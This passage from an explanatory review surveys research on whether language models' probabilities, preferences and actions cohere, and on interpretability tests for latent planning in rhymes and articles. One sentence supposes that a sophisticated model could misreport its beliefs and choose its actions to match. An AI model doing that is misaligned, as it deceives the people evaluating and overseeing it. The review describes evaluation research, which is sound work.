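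Subtracting the first answer from 100% is the correct way to apply the rule, so for normalisation the two explanations predict the same answers. A tester could tell them apart by replacing the model's first answer with one that it would almost never give, such as 5%. A model that only matches numbers should put the opposite event at 95%. A model that also uses its own estimate for Taiwan should dispute the planted figure or give a number below 95%. Filbry and colleagues did not try this. In Huang and Zhang's experiment with moral verdicts, most models returned to their usual answer when the planted one was unusual for them, which suggests that models do not always follow the history. But a verdict on a story, unlike a probability, does not arithmetically constrain the next answer.

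Coherence within a chat does not make forecasts from different chats coherent with each other. If a company's staff ask a model about different risks in separate sessions and add up the results, the total may not correspond to any consistent view.

### Measuring the size of a contradiction

Counting violations gives a gap of one point the same weight as a gap of forty. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) instead measures inconsistency by the largest profit per dollar staked that a bettor could guarantee by betting against a model's answers. Andrews and Sarkar gave 15 models the past 60 daily returns of an unnamed share and asked, in separate sessions, how likely the next day's return was to fall within various ranges. Four basic ranges can be combined into 14 events to ask about, excluding the impossible event and the certain one.

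In one case, the model put the chance of a small fall in a share's price at 40.00%, a small rise at 38.33%, and one or the other at 81.67%. The first two figures add up to 78.33%, which is 3.34 points too low. A bettor who splits a dollar equally among the three events, buying the first two tickets and selling the third, makes about 1.1 cents whatever the share does. This guaranteed profit also equals the smallest adjustment that would make the forecasts consistent, which here means raising the first two figures and lowering the third by about 1.1 points each.

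Guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar for gpt-oss-120b to about 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. Accuracy varied much less, with the average squared error of the forecasts between 0.197 and 0.216 for all the models. Always answering 50% would score 0.25. Daily share prices are hard to predict, which probably limited how much better the good forecasters could score. More coherent models still tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

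Details of the prompt changed coherence even when the events stayed the same. Coherence improved when the prompt included a count of how many past returns fell in each range, but worsened when the prompt told the model to do the counting. The supplied counts probably helped because they gave every session the same starting point. Naming the company made the forecasts slightly less coherent, and adding a news headline made them much less coherent. Irrelevant details increased incoherence by up to ten times. The forecasts were also less coherent when Andrews and Sarkar included events that linked two shares or several days. Adding events to a set can raise the guaranteed profit but never lower it, so they also compared sets of equal size. Forecasts for the sets with richer logical connections were still less coherent.

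### One hidden belief behind many answers

People rarely give exactly coherent probabilities either, yet it is often useful to say what they believe. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) therefore uses a looser standard of agreement, the interpretationist test of belief applied to numbers. If a model has a degree of belief about some fact, an observer who infers that degree from some of the model's answers should be able to predict the others.

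They used three subjects: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly a werewolf, and which of two versions of a social-science survey experiment produced the higher average result. Each subject had 500 cases, and nine models answered 16 prompts about every case. One prompt asked for a probability and two for a choice among five levels of likelihood. The other 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. One of these left the criterion open, and the remaining 12 presented four levels of required confidence in three ways:

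| Stated threshold | Terms of a bet | Costs of a mistake | Belief needed to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act if at least 33.3% likely | Win 2 points or lose 1 | A missed case is 2 times as bad as a false alarm | 33.3% |
| Act if at least 20% likely | Win 4 points or lose 1 | 4 times as bad | 20% |
| Act if at least 10% likely | Win 9 points or lose 1 | 9 times as bad | 10% |
| Act if at least 5% likely | Win 19 points or lose 1 | 19 times as bad | 5% |

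Smolin and Wilder assumed that one hidden number *z*, between 0 and 1, lies behind all 16 answers about a case. The probability that the model states should scatter around *z*. For each decision prompt *j*, the chance that the model acts should rise with *z*:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{act})}{1-P(\text{act})} = \alpha_j + \beta_j \log\frac{z}{1-z}, \qquad \beta_j > 0$$

The constants α and β together determine the belief at which the model is equally likely to act or not, and β also sets how sharply it switches. For example, with a threshold of 20% and a β of 3, the model would act 8% of the time at a belief of 10% and 83% of the time at a belief of 30%. A steeper curve would be closer to a fixed rule. Restricting the formula to rising curves matters because, without limits, a single number could encode any behaviour.

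The researchers fitted the constants on one set of cases and made predictions for another. They inferred *z* from the three likelihood answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. For highly capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and explained 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. Less capable models were much harder to predict. Adding a second hidden number or allowing more flexible curves did not detectably improve the predictions.

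Smolin and Wilder also ran a harder test of whether the inferred beliefs carried over to unfamiliar prompts. They fitted the formula to two of the three presentations and predicted decisions in the third, or fitted it to two subjects and predicted decisions about the third. Predictions stayed accurate for the most capable models even when both the presentation and the subject were new, but became much less accurate for weaker models.

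A single request for a probability measured the hidden belief well. In the best models, the answer retained more than 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers together. Weaker models' decisions also followed a hidden belief to some extent, but the wording affected how strong that belief had to be before they acted. They often needed more confidence to accept a bet than to act on an equivalent threshold, though Smolin and Wilder point out that caution about betting could be rational. The strongest models showed little of this difference.

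These results are compatible with the Dutch books. Someone who puts a candidate's chances at 50% in one chat and 45% in another can be offered bets that guarantee a loss, but an observer who assumes a belief of about 48% will predict most of their decisions correctly. A model's answers can also be predictable across cases for a fairly shallow reason. If a model based every answer about kidney disease on the patient's age, one hidden number would predict its answers very well, because older patients would get higher risk estimates and more screening. Interpretationists can accept this as a crude belief about risk, while sceptics, as the researchers acknowledge, can accept all the results and still deny that they are evidence of belief.

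### How a belief forms during reasoning

Keeping the patient the same and varying only the model's reasoning removes the effect of age. Smolin and Wilder did this with Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. For each of 30 cases in every subject, they had the model write five separate discussions of the question without asking it for a probability. They then sampled five independent probabilities from each discussion. If the discussions only repeated what the model's weights already made likely, answers that followed different discussions would differ no more than answers that followed the same one.

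Answers that followed the same discussion were clearly more alike than answers that followed different ones. Typically, about half of the variation in a model's probabilities for a single case came from which discussion it had written before answering. A chance difference early in the reasoning can therefore lead one copy of a model to rate a player as probably a werewolf and another copy to rate the same player as probably not one, even though both were given the same transcript.

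In a larger version of the test, the researchers wrote 20 discussions per case and collected all 16 answers after each. A belief inferred from some of the answers generally predicted other answers better when they followed the same discussion than when they followed a different discussion of the same case. Predictions across discussions still usually beat guessing, so the copies had a good deal in common. The weights seem to give the copies a shared leaning, which each copy's reasoning then adjusts.

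This is one reason why answers in separate chats are inconsistent, at least for models that reason before answering. Each chat starts its own line of reasoning and may arrive at a somewhat different belief. For questions that take little thought, attributing beliefs to the model's weights may predict its behaviour well enough, but after a long discussion it is better to attribute them to the individual conversation. The experiment doesn't show whether the discussions moved the models closer to the truth, and it didn't include either of the two strongest models in the study.

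### Consistent answers that are wrong

A forecaster who gives a 90% chance of rain and a 10% chance of no rain every morning is coherent, but badly miscalibrated if it rains on half the days. Andrews and Sarkar describe a more extreme case, in which a forecaster is certain that every share will rise by exactly 150%. No bettor could guarantee a profit from these forecasts, although anyone who bet against them would almost certainly make money.

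The hidden-belief test has the same limitation. Coherence rules out some sets of answers, but those that remain include wrong ones. A model that estimated every patient's risk of kidney disease at twice its true value, and decided accordingly, would be as predictable as one that got the risks right.

Even so, consistency is some evidence of accuracy. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, put an irrelevant sentence on the same general topic before each question and measured how much the answers changed. For example, they put a remark about tourists at a castle before an arithmetic problem about visitors to Buckingham Palace. On school arithmetic, a correct answer was more stable than an incorrect one about 92% of the time, on average across 16 models. On high-school statistics the figure was 60%, not far above the 50% expected by chance. A model that has learned the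 wrong formula will give the same wrong answer whichever irrelevant sentence is added, so measuring stability can't reveal such errors.

### Preferences

Preferences have no right answer to check against, so coherence matters more as a test. The usual requirement is that they are not circular. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested this on 23 models with 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They repeatedly asked each model which of two events it would prefer, and swapped the order of the options so that a habit of choosing the first one would count as indifference rather than a preference.

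They then gave every event *x* a utility, a number for how much the model values it. Because the choices vary, each utility is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

$$P(x \text{ preferred to } y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

Φ converts the gap between the means, divided by the combined spread, into a probability. A gap equal to the combined spread gives a probability of 84%. The better a single set of utilities reproduces all the choices, the more coherent the preferences are.

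Circular preferences became rarer as models grew more capable. In the largest models, preferences were circular in fewer than 1% of randomly chosen trios of events, compared with the 25% expected if each choice were a coin toss. Larger models also chose more decisively. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models develop value systems in a meaningful sense, and that these become more coherent as models get larger.

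Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, object that it is easy to fit utilities to a fixed list of choices. They argue that real values should extend to new cases. From 100 of the earlier study's events they built "ladders" of seven versions, each better than the one below in a single respect. To give an invented example, a ladder might run from a fig tree that barely survives to one that thrives and bears fruit. They compared every version with 30 unrelated events, 20 times each. A model that chooses a healthy fig tree over a new library card half the time should choose a thriving one at least as often. A ladder passed against an event if the model never chose a version less often than the one below it.

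On average, 59.5% of these comparisons passed, with a range from 10.1% to 80.1%. When the models compared two versions from the same ladder directly, they picked the better one 97% of the time. But when they compared each version with an outside event, they sometimes chose the better version less often than the worse one. Failures were most common for personal freedom and religion, and least common for life and species. The researchers suggest that the models reproduce real disagreements in their training text.

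Larger models were not consistently more coherent, and reasoning made more difference than size within the GPT-5.4 family. The table also includes a second measure, the share of comparisons in which the choices showed a statistically reliable trend across the seven rungs:

| Model | Never fell: reasoning off → on | Reliable trend: reasoning off → on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% → 58.2% | 86.1% → 76.8% |
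| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% → 74.3% | 82.3% → 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% → 58.6% | 77.2% → 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% → 80.1% | 63.5% → 58.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% → 74.0% | 89.6% → 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% → 70.7% | 79.1% → 75.8% |

Nano with reasoning beat the full-size GPT-5.4 without it. Outside that family, the gains from reasoning were small, and GLM-4.5 got worse. But the second measure fell for all six models when they reasoned. A model can pass the main test with a flat line by always choosing the fig over the library card, whatever state the fig is in. Some of the improvement from reasoning may therefore come from models that decided by topic and ignored the rungs. Opus 4.6 had the highest pass rate and the fewest reliable trends, which fits this explanation.

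A base model had the lowest score, 10.1%. The researchers measured its choices from exact token probabilities, so tiny dips that 20 yes-or-no choices would miss lowered its score. This makes the score hard to compare with the others.

The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. A drop from 90% to 80% between neighbouring rungs fails the ladder test, but it doesn't make the model's preferences circular, since the model still prefers both versions to the outside event. So a model can have a stable broad ranking but handle fine differences badly. Ajayi and colleagues undermine the claim that coherence simply grows with scale, at least for recent models. They note that developers often train small models on the outputs of larger ones, which makes the effect of size alone hard to isolate.

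### Stated beliefs and actions

A model's answers to a survey can agree perfectly with one another and still bear little relation to what it does. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) asked seven models how likely various future events were. In a separate exchange, they gave each model $100 to bet on the same events at prediction-market odds and told it to bet in line with its beliefs. A model that believes an event is 70% likely should bet on it at market odds of 50% and against it at market odds of 80%.

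Each model bet on the side favoured by its stated belief at most 79% of the time, and the GPT-4o models often did so less than half the time. The models mostly understood the task, since six of the seven always picked the right side when the event was a fair coin toss. They also tended to choose the same side when the researchers changed the instructions about risk, so their bets were not random.

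One defence is that the market price gave the models new evidence after they had stated their beliefs. A model that said 70% has good reason to move up when it learns that other forecasters say 80%. This justifies a smaller bet against the event, or no bet if the model adopts the market's figure. It doesn't justify betting on the event, which would make sense only if the model's estimate rose above 80%. Some models may instead have backed the more likely outcome and ignored the price. The coin toss can't rule this out, because neither side of a fair coin is more likely.

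Two further tests involved no betting. In one, the models could look up trivia answers with a search tool that the prompt described as reliable, but were told to use it only when unsure. In the other, a user told the model that its answer was wrong. Models should search more and give way more readily when their confidence is low. Most did so to a moderate degree, but for some combinations of model and confidence measure, searching was almost unrelated to confidence. Pal and colleagues also found that well-calibrated models were hardly more likely than poorly calibrated ones to act on their confidence (an average correlation of 0.17), though seven models are too few to measure this precisely. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that models with informative confidence estimates kept answering even when the penalty for a mistake made it better to abstain.

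The strongest models Smolin and Wilder tested did much better at similar decisions. Those models were newer and wrote out their reasoning before every answer, and the odds in their bets gave no information about the event. Any of these differences could explain the better results, so the two studies don't show that newer models have closed the gap.

Both studies compare actions with a rule that the prompt supplies. Real decisions seldom come with such a rule. For example, a cautious doctor may order a test at a risk of 5%, while another waits for 20%. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduces tests that don't require knowing what the model values. Suppose a model gives two groups of patients the same 30% risk of heart disease, then diagnoses it in only one group. If that group does have more heart disease, the model's decision used information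 that its stated probability didn't reflect.

They tried this on four medical tasks, asking for the risk and the diagnosis in separate chats. In all 16 combinations of model and task, the decision added information about the patient's true condition beyond the stated probability, though usually a modest amount. Adding the decision improved predictions of the condition by about 15% on average for Llama 4 Scout, and by 5% to 6% for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. The models' choices also mostly moved in the right direction as the stated risk rose, with the clear exception of Llama on childhood fevers.

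Yamin and colleagues compared these results with those from a test of probabilities alone. If a patient is equally likely to have a symptom or not, and the risk of disease is 30% with it and 10% without it, the overall risk has to be 20%. The models often broke this rule, and those whose decisions matched their stated risks did not necessarily follow it better. A Dutch book therefore can't replace a test of the actions when a tester wants to know whether a model's probabilities guide them. Even perfect results on both tests wouldn't show that a model reports its beliefs truthfully, because, as Yamin and colleagues point out, a sufficiently sophisticated model could misreport its beliefs and choose its actions to match.

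## Testing for planning within a reply

Comparing finished answers shows whether they agree, but not how a model got from the start of a sentence to its end. If the model tells the fig owner, "Check the soil first, because if it is wet you should look at the roots," it may have planned to mention the roots from the first word, or it may have chosen that ending only after writing "because if it is wet." Fluent structure is poor evidence of a plan because most half-finished sentences can end well in many ways, and a model trained on trillions of words will nearly always find one.

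Researchers call a plan latent if the model does not write it out in its chain of thought. They have to look inside the network to find one, so most of the evidence comes from models with public weights, and the rest comes from companies that study their own models.

### Why a predictable word may not be a planned one

The simplest internal test uses a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict a later word from the network's activity at an earlier point. If the probe succeeds, the earlier activity already contained information about the later word. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, argue that this is not enough to show planning. If a model is writing 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe could probably predict many future tokens, but the model needs no plan because each number follows from the one before.

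The researchers repeated an earlier probing experiment to see how much this matters. Models read the first sentence of a children's story and had to add a sentence introducing a new animal. From the activity at the end of the prompt, a probe predicted which of the four most common animals Llama 3 8B would choose, scoring 0.6 to 0.7 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They then replaced that activity, in every layer, with the activity from a prompt that had led to a different animal. If this activity held the plan, the model should have switched to that other animal. That happened in fewer than 10% of cases for every model they tested, and the animal usually stayed the same.

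The stories also contained no sign of preparation. In one, "a small, curious fox darted into the garage", and those adjectives would suit many animals. The models could have stored the choice at several positions, in which case replacing it at one would have little effect. Even so, the probe's success did not show that the models used the information the probe detected.

*Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measures the statistical dependence between early activity and later decisions, an approach similar to probing. The dependence reached further ahead in some tasks than in others. When the networks did not take a correct route, they still encoded it more strongly than unrelated decoys. These results show what information is available for planning, but only an intervention can show whether a model uses it.

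### Two conditions and a procedure

Hanna and Ameisen set two conditions for latent planning, forward planning and backward planning. In forward planning, an internal representation of a word or concept causes the model to write it at least two tokens later. In backward planning, the same representation causes the model to write words that prepare for that word or concept.

In their example, "The capital of Texas is Austin" meets only the first condition. A model may already represent Austin when it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". But the model would probably have written "is" next anyway, since predicting that word doesn't require knowing the capital. The model worked out the answer early but didn't use it to choose the words leading up to it.

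A test of both conditions has these steps:

1. Choose a task in which a later word restricts an earlier one, so that preparation is visible.
2. Find internal features that are active before the earlier word and seem to represent the later one.
3. Suppress them where the model succeeds and amplify them where it fails.
4. Substitute another target by suppressing the features for one word and activating those for another.
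5. Let the model continue, and check both the later word and the words before it. Do the same with randomly chosen features for comparison.

Replacing a model's planned word with another is stronger evidence of planning than suppressing the planned word. Disrupting a model can make it drop a word for many reasons, but is unlikely to make it write a specific new word, and prepare for it, by accident.

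### Features that stand for words

To carry out the second step, researchers need to find "accountant" somewhere in a network's activity. Besides attention, each layer contains a block called an MLP that processes every position separately. Its individual numbers are hard to interpret because most of them respond to several unrelated things. A transcoder is a second, much wider network that learns to imitate the block using numbers that are easier to read. From the block's input **h**, it computes a long list **z** and then an approximation of the block's output:

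$$\mathbf{z} = f(\mathbf{W}_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \tilde{\mathbf{h}}' = \mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

The matrices **W** and vectors **b** come from training, and *f* sets negative values to zero. Training also pushes most entries of **z** to zero, so only a few are active on any text. Each entry is called a feature, and ideally it responds to one concept. The transcoders that Hanna and Ameisen used have 163,840 features per layer. To label a feature, a researcher looks at the texts that activate it most and the words its output makes more likely.

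Researchers intervene by changing **z** to a new list **z′** and adding the difference, **W**dec(**z′** − **z**), to the block's real output. For example, if the accountant feature has a value of 4, removing it subtracts four times its output vector. Raising it to five times its usual value, or 20, adds sixteen times that vector.

Transcoders are imperfect imitations. If one has no feature for a word, a plan involving that word can go unnoticed.

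### "An" before "accountant"

In their simplest test, Hanna and Ameisen gave models an example followed by an unfinished sentence: "Someone who studies living organisms is a biologist. Someone who handles financial records is". The expected continuation is "an accountant". To write "an" for the right reason, the model has to choose a word starting with a vowel before it writes the article.

They used 458 such descriptions of professions and objects, of which 105 called for "an". A model that always wrote "a" would be right 77% of the time, so they reported recall, the share of cases calling for each article in which the model wrote it:

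| Qwen-3 model | Recall of "a" | Recall of "an" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B and 1.7B | above 80% | 0% |
| 4B and 8B | above 80% | intermediate, rising with size |
| 14B | above 80% | above 80% |

The researchers then traced which features had contributed to the 14B model's "an". Features for accounting activated features that promote the word "accountant", which in turn activated others that promote "an". To test this chain, the researchers set the features for the planned word to zero in sentences that the models had completed correctly. The probability of the right article fell for words that needed "an" and hardly changed for words that needed "a". In sentences that the models had completed incorrectly, raising the features for the planned word to five times their usual strength made "an" much more probable. Removing random features occasionally made the results worse, and amplifying them gave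 no similar improvement.

"A" is more common than "an", so a model can write "a biologist" correctly by defaulting to "a" and choosing the noun afterwards. Only a correct "an" suggests that the model chose the noun before the article.

"An" and "accountant" often occur together, so the vector for the noun might also make "an" more likely directly. In that case, the model would get the article right without working back from the noun. To check, the researchers changed the accountant features again but held all other features fixed, leaving only the accountant features' direct effect on the output. Removing the accountant features now did less damage, and amplifying them hurt as often as it helped. Most of the benefit therefore came through intermediate features such as those that promote "an".

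Another objection is that a model might treat "an accountant" as a single unit spread over two tokens. Hanna and Ameisen address this with a second task. Some animals leave a group, and the model has to write how many remain, as in "there is 1 dog" or "there are 2 dogs". The verb and the number are less likely to form a single unit, but the results were similar. Models with 8 billion parameters or more always wrote "is" when it was correct, while the smallest failed.

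The smaller models wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog", with the right number after the wrong verb. These mistakes show that they could do the arithmetic but had not prepared for the answer when they chose the verb. Larger models, which can choose a verb to fit the coming number, sometimes chose a number to fit the verb instead. When the researchers forced the 14B and 32B models to start with the wrong "is", they tended to write "1" whatever the correct number was.

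The same method worked less well in other languages. In Spanish, where the article depends on the noun's gender, the models had few features for the planned noun, and changing those had little effect. In Chinese, numbers take a measure word that depends on the noun, like "loaf" in "a loaf of bread". Swapping features between ten sentences changed the measure word as expected in about 20% of cases for the smallest model and 52% for the largest. About half of that effect was direct, so the Chinese result is weaker evidence of a separate backward step.

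These experiments are the clearest evidence of backward planning in open models, but the plan covers very little text. The model has in effect answered the question before it writes the grammatical article, and the answer then influences that one word.

### The rabbit and the carrot

Rhyme needs a longer plan because the second line has to make sense and also end with the right sound, which is difficult if the writer thinks of the rhyme only at the last word. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". According to their analysis, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line.

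Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) recount in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* that suppressing the "rabbit" features changed the ending from "like a starving rabbit" to "a powerful habit". The words before "rabbit" changed too, which suggests that the expected rhyme had shaped them. When the Anthropic team injected a feature for an arbitrary word in 25 other poems, the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. They found features for the planned word in only about half of the poems they examined, so either their tools missed some features or the model does not always plan.

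Nainani and colleagues gave the same first line to Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model from Google. It wrote, "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They looked for a feature that promoted a specific later word. Suppressing the feature also had to change the next token, change at least one token between that and the later word, and remove the later word. No feature met all these conditions. Features promoting "habit" affected the result only just before the word appeared, when cues about its sound combined with cues about compulsion from "had to grab". The researchers' working hypothesis is that the model improvised.

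The same model did appear to plan in some programming tasks. In one, it had to sort pairs by their second element, which has index 1 in Python. Just before the model wrote a comma, a feature was already promoting the "1" it would need eight tokens later. When the researchers suppressed that feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, never wrote the "1", and produced a function that failed. In other tasks, and sometimes at the next token of the same task, it improvised. Nainani and colleagues left cases undecided when the later word was already in the prompt or when suppression turned the output into nonsense. But their test relies on suppression alone, so in some of the remaining cases suppression could have disrupted the model in another way rather than removed a plan.

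### Signs of planning in 23 models

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) used a simpler method in *What's the Plan?*, one that needs no transcoder, and reached a much broader conclusion. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters on ten groups of rhyming words. Much as Bigelow and colleagues did in the persona experiments, they steered the models with the difference in average activity between two sets of text. To make a model rhyme with "pain" instead of "sick", they calculated this difference between first lines that set up each rhyme. They then added 1.5 times the difference at one position in a new poem, either the last word of its first line or the line break.

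Most models then produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally produced the correct one. The rest of the line changed too. After a first line ending in "wing", Gemma 2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When pushed towards words like "night", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

To test whether the earlier words prepared for the rhyme, the researchers deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then asked the model to finish what remained, such as "And stood for years, enduring every". If the line had been written to rhyme with "trick", words with that rhyme should come up unusually often, and they did in every model. A shared topic could explain some of this, since lines that end in "night" are often about darkness. The altered poems are better evidence because their first lines stayed the same, and their unfinished second lines favoured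 the new rhyme about as strongly as ordinary lines favoured the original one.

All 23 models also changed their articles in a question-answering test, writing "an" less often and "a" more often when the researchers pushed them from an answer like "eye" towards "heart". This seems to conflict with the finding that the smallest Qwen-3 models never write "an" before "accountant", but the two studies used different tasks and interventions. An average over questions answered with "an eye" may contain a preference for "an" as well as the idea of an eye, and Maar and colleagues, unlike Hanna and Ameisen, did not block that direct route.

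### Little preparation in Qwen-3's couplets

Hanna and Ameisen also studied rhyme, using 985 opening lines. Qwen-3 14B rhymed correctly about 60% of the time, mostly by a method that looks more like improvisation than planning. It began the second line with little planning for how the line would end. Near the end, features that detect the approaching end of a line caused the model to attend to the first line and retrieve the sound it had to match. When the researchers suppressed these features in couplets that the models had rhymed correctly, all but the smallest model rhymed less than 20% of the time.

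The researchers next suppressed the sound features at the end of the first line and substituted those from another couplet. The larger models used the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. The words in the middle of the second line also changed, and in the 8B and 14B models they changed more than random sampling would explain.

But those words can change without preparing for the new rhyme. To check, the researchers removed the last word from both the original line and the altered one, then had the model finish each while still pushing it towards the new rhyme. It reached that rhyme about equally often from both. If the altered line had prepared for the rhyme, the model should have reached it more often from that line. The larger models showed a slight trend in that direction, and in some of their couplets, features for a specific word, such as "night", appeared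 just before a phrase like "in the night".

Hanna and Ameisen activated such features in ordinary stories. Sometimes the model built a phrase that suited the word, such as "a recurring dream". In the 14B model, only about 10% of the continuations contained the word, made sense and adapted to fit it. They conclude that forward planning develops before backward planning, and that planning several tokens ahead is still rare at this size.

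### Where the rhyme information sits

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested whether 14 models with up to 70 billion parameters store a plan for the rhyme at the line break or return to the first line whenever they need the rhyme. Only a stored plan would show that a model had done some work before starting the second line. Probes could predict the coming rhyme from activity at the line break, and did so better in the largest model of each family.

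The researchers then replaced the activity at one position with activity from a poem that had a different rhyme, such as "fear" instead of "fright". The table shows how often the second line took the new rhyme when they did this in all layers at once:

| Model | Replaced at the rhyme word | Replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 63% | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
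| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3-27B relied on information stored at the line break. Around layer 30 of 62, influence shifted from the rhyme word to the line break. Five attention heads accounted for about 90% of the effect at the line break. The other models also had information about the rhyme at the line break but hardly used it. The experiment used only five pairs of poems, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the contrast between the models is large. Maar and colleagues likewise found that changing the activity at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

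Work on still smaller models shows how easily the injection position can be misinterpreted. In April 2026, *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) reported a replication of the Claude result in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. As in Claude, injecting a rhyme worked at only one position. A correction in July identified that position as the last token of the prompt, immediately before the rhyming word, rather than the line break. By then the model had nothing left to plan, and the injected feature could have directly caused it to output the word.

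A follow-up, *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026), had the models write the whole line. In Gemma 2 2B, injecting a word at the line break made that word the first of the new line in 703 of 720 samples, but did not redirect the rhyme at the end. In a separate test without a transcoder, Jacopin took two poems that differed only in the last word of the third line, and replaced the model's entire internal state at one poem's line break with its state at the other's. The fourth line took the new rhyme in 11 of 1,260 samples, compared with 4 without the replacement. The experiment could have detected a rate as low as 1.4%, so the line break in this model has very little influence on the rhyme, if any. Jacopin describes the plan as "not recovered" rather than refuted, because the model is far smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku.

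### How the tests account for the disagreement

Part of the dispute is about what counts as a plan. Each group set different requirements:

| Study | What should happen to the later word | What should happen to the words before it |
|---|---|---|
| Nainani and colleagues | It disappears when a feature promoting it is suppressed | The next token and at least one other change |
| Maar and colleagues | It takes the new rhyme | They favour the new rhyme even without the first line |
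| Hanna and Ameisen | It takes the new rhyme | They make the new rhyme easier to reach than the original words did |
| Ma and Rui | It takes the new rhyme | No requirement |

The two tests of preparation gave different results for the same family of models, Qwen3. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so their test could detect even a slight hint of the rhyme in the second. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and continued to push the model towards the new rhyme, which could hide a slight hint. Both findings could be true if the hint in the middle of the second line is too weak to make much difference when the model can still use the first.

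How strict a definition of planning is also depends on what it counts as a target. Nainani and colleagues looked for features that promote a specific word, so their test could have missed a plan in which Gemma settled only on ending with the sound in "grab it" and chose between "rabbit" and "habit" later. The averages used by Maar and colleagues would detect such a plan, but they would also detect a plain record of how the first line ended. Changing that record alters the rhyme even in a model that uses it only when choosing the rhyming word. A successful change of rhyme is therefore weak evidence of a plan on its own, and most of the evidence has to come from the words between the end of the first line and the rhyme.

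A plan also doesn't have to be stored at the line break. A model could use the rhyme word in the first line throughout the second to choose its words. That would satisfy both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions, although replacing the line break would have no effect. Ma and Rui's results rule out one storage place in most of their models but don't show whether those models prepared for the rhyme, because the researchers counted only the endings.

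Technical choices can change a result as much as definitions do. In Jacopin's tests, the best injection strength varied from 1 to 25 between set-ups. In one small model, choosing a different feature for the same rhyme raised the injected word's probability from 3.5 times its baseline to almost 34,000 times, but that was still only 0.9%. Reports that give only the ratio can make a negligible effect look large.

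The models also seem to differ. Ma and Rui applied the same test to all their models and found one clear exception. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, because the 70-billion-parameter Llama did not behave like the 27-billion-parameter Gemma.

### How far ahead the evidence reaches

Newer evidence comes from Claude Opus 4.6, a large commercial model. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (May 2026) presents a method that translates a model's internal activity into sentences, and the translations indicate that Claude plans to end the carrot couplet with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. The translations are easier to read than a list of features, but like a probe they show what information is present, not whether the model uses it. A commentary,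 *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, notes that the translations can contain false statements. It adds that editing them changed the model's output in specific examples, which is the kind of evidence a claim of planning needs.

Most of the mechanistic evidence comes from models with fewer than about 30 billion parameters and covers short spans. The article "an" comes one word before "accountant", and a rhyme comes perhaps six to eight words after the line break. None of these experiments tests for a plan that extends over several sentences, such as advice to check a fig's soil, then its roots, then its light. They also don't test whether a choice lasts into the next turn.

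Hanna and Ameisen suggest that researchers could trace a broader action, such as making a particular recommendation, by first finding a direction in the network's activity that corresponds to it. In the fig example, a tester could look for a representation of "inspect the roots" while the model is still writing about the soil. If suppressing that representation removed the advice about the roots and also changed the reason given for checking the soil, that would be evidence of a plan.

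Results from small models may also generalize poorly to models trained differently. During pre-training, a network that fails to predict "an" still receives the correct "an" from the text before it has to predict "accountant", so poor preparation does it little harm. In reinforcement learning on its own replies, a model has to continue from its own mistakes. Hanna and Ameisen think this could encourage more planning, but their experiments did not compare the two kinds of training.

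## Testing for commitments and goals that last across turns

Some choices have to last for a whole conversation, not just for one line of verse as a planned rhyme does. Suppose a user gives a chat model a list of ten animals and asks it to choose one secretly, then answer yes-or-no questions about it. The model replies that it has chosen, says that the animal is a mammal and is larger than a dog, and eventually confirms the user's guess that it is the panda. A person who gave those answers would have had the panda in mind from the start, but the model may not have chosen any animal when it said it had.

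### How the answers can fit when nothing was chosen

Suppose six of the ten animals are mammals and three of those are larger than a dog. A player who picks an animal at random in advance will pick the panda in one game out of ten. Another player picks nothing, says "yes" to the first question with probability 6/10 and to the second with probability 3/6, and settles on one of the three remaining animals only at the end. The chance that this player ends up with the panda, after the same two answers, is:

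$$\frac{6}{10} \times \frac{3}{6} \times \frac{1}{3} = \frac{1}{10}$$

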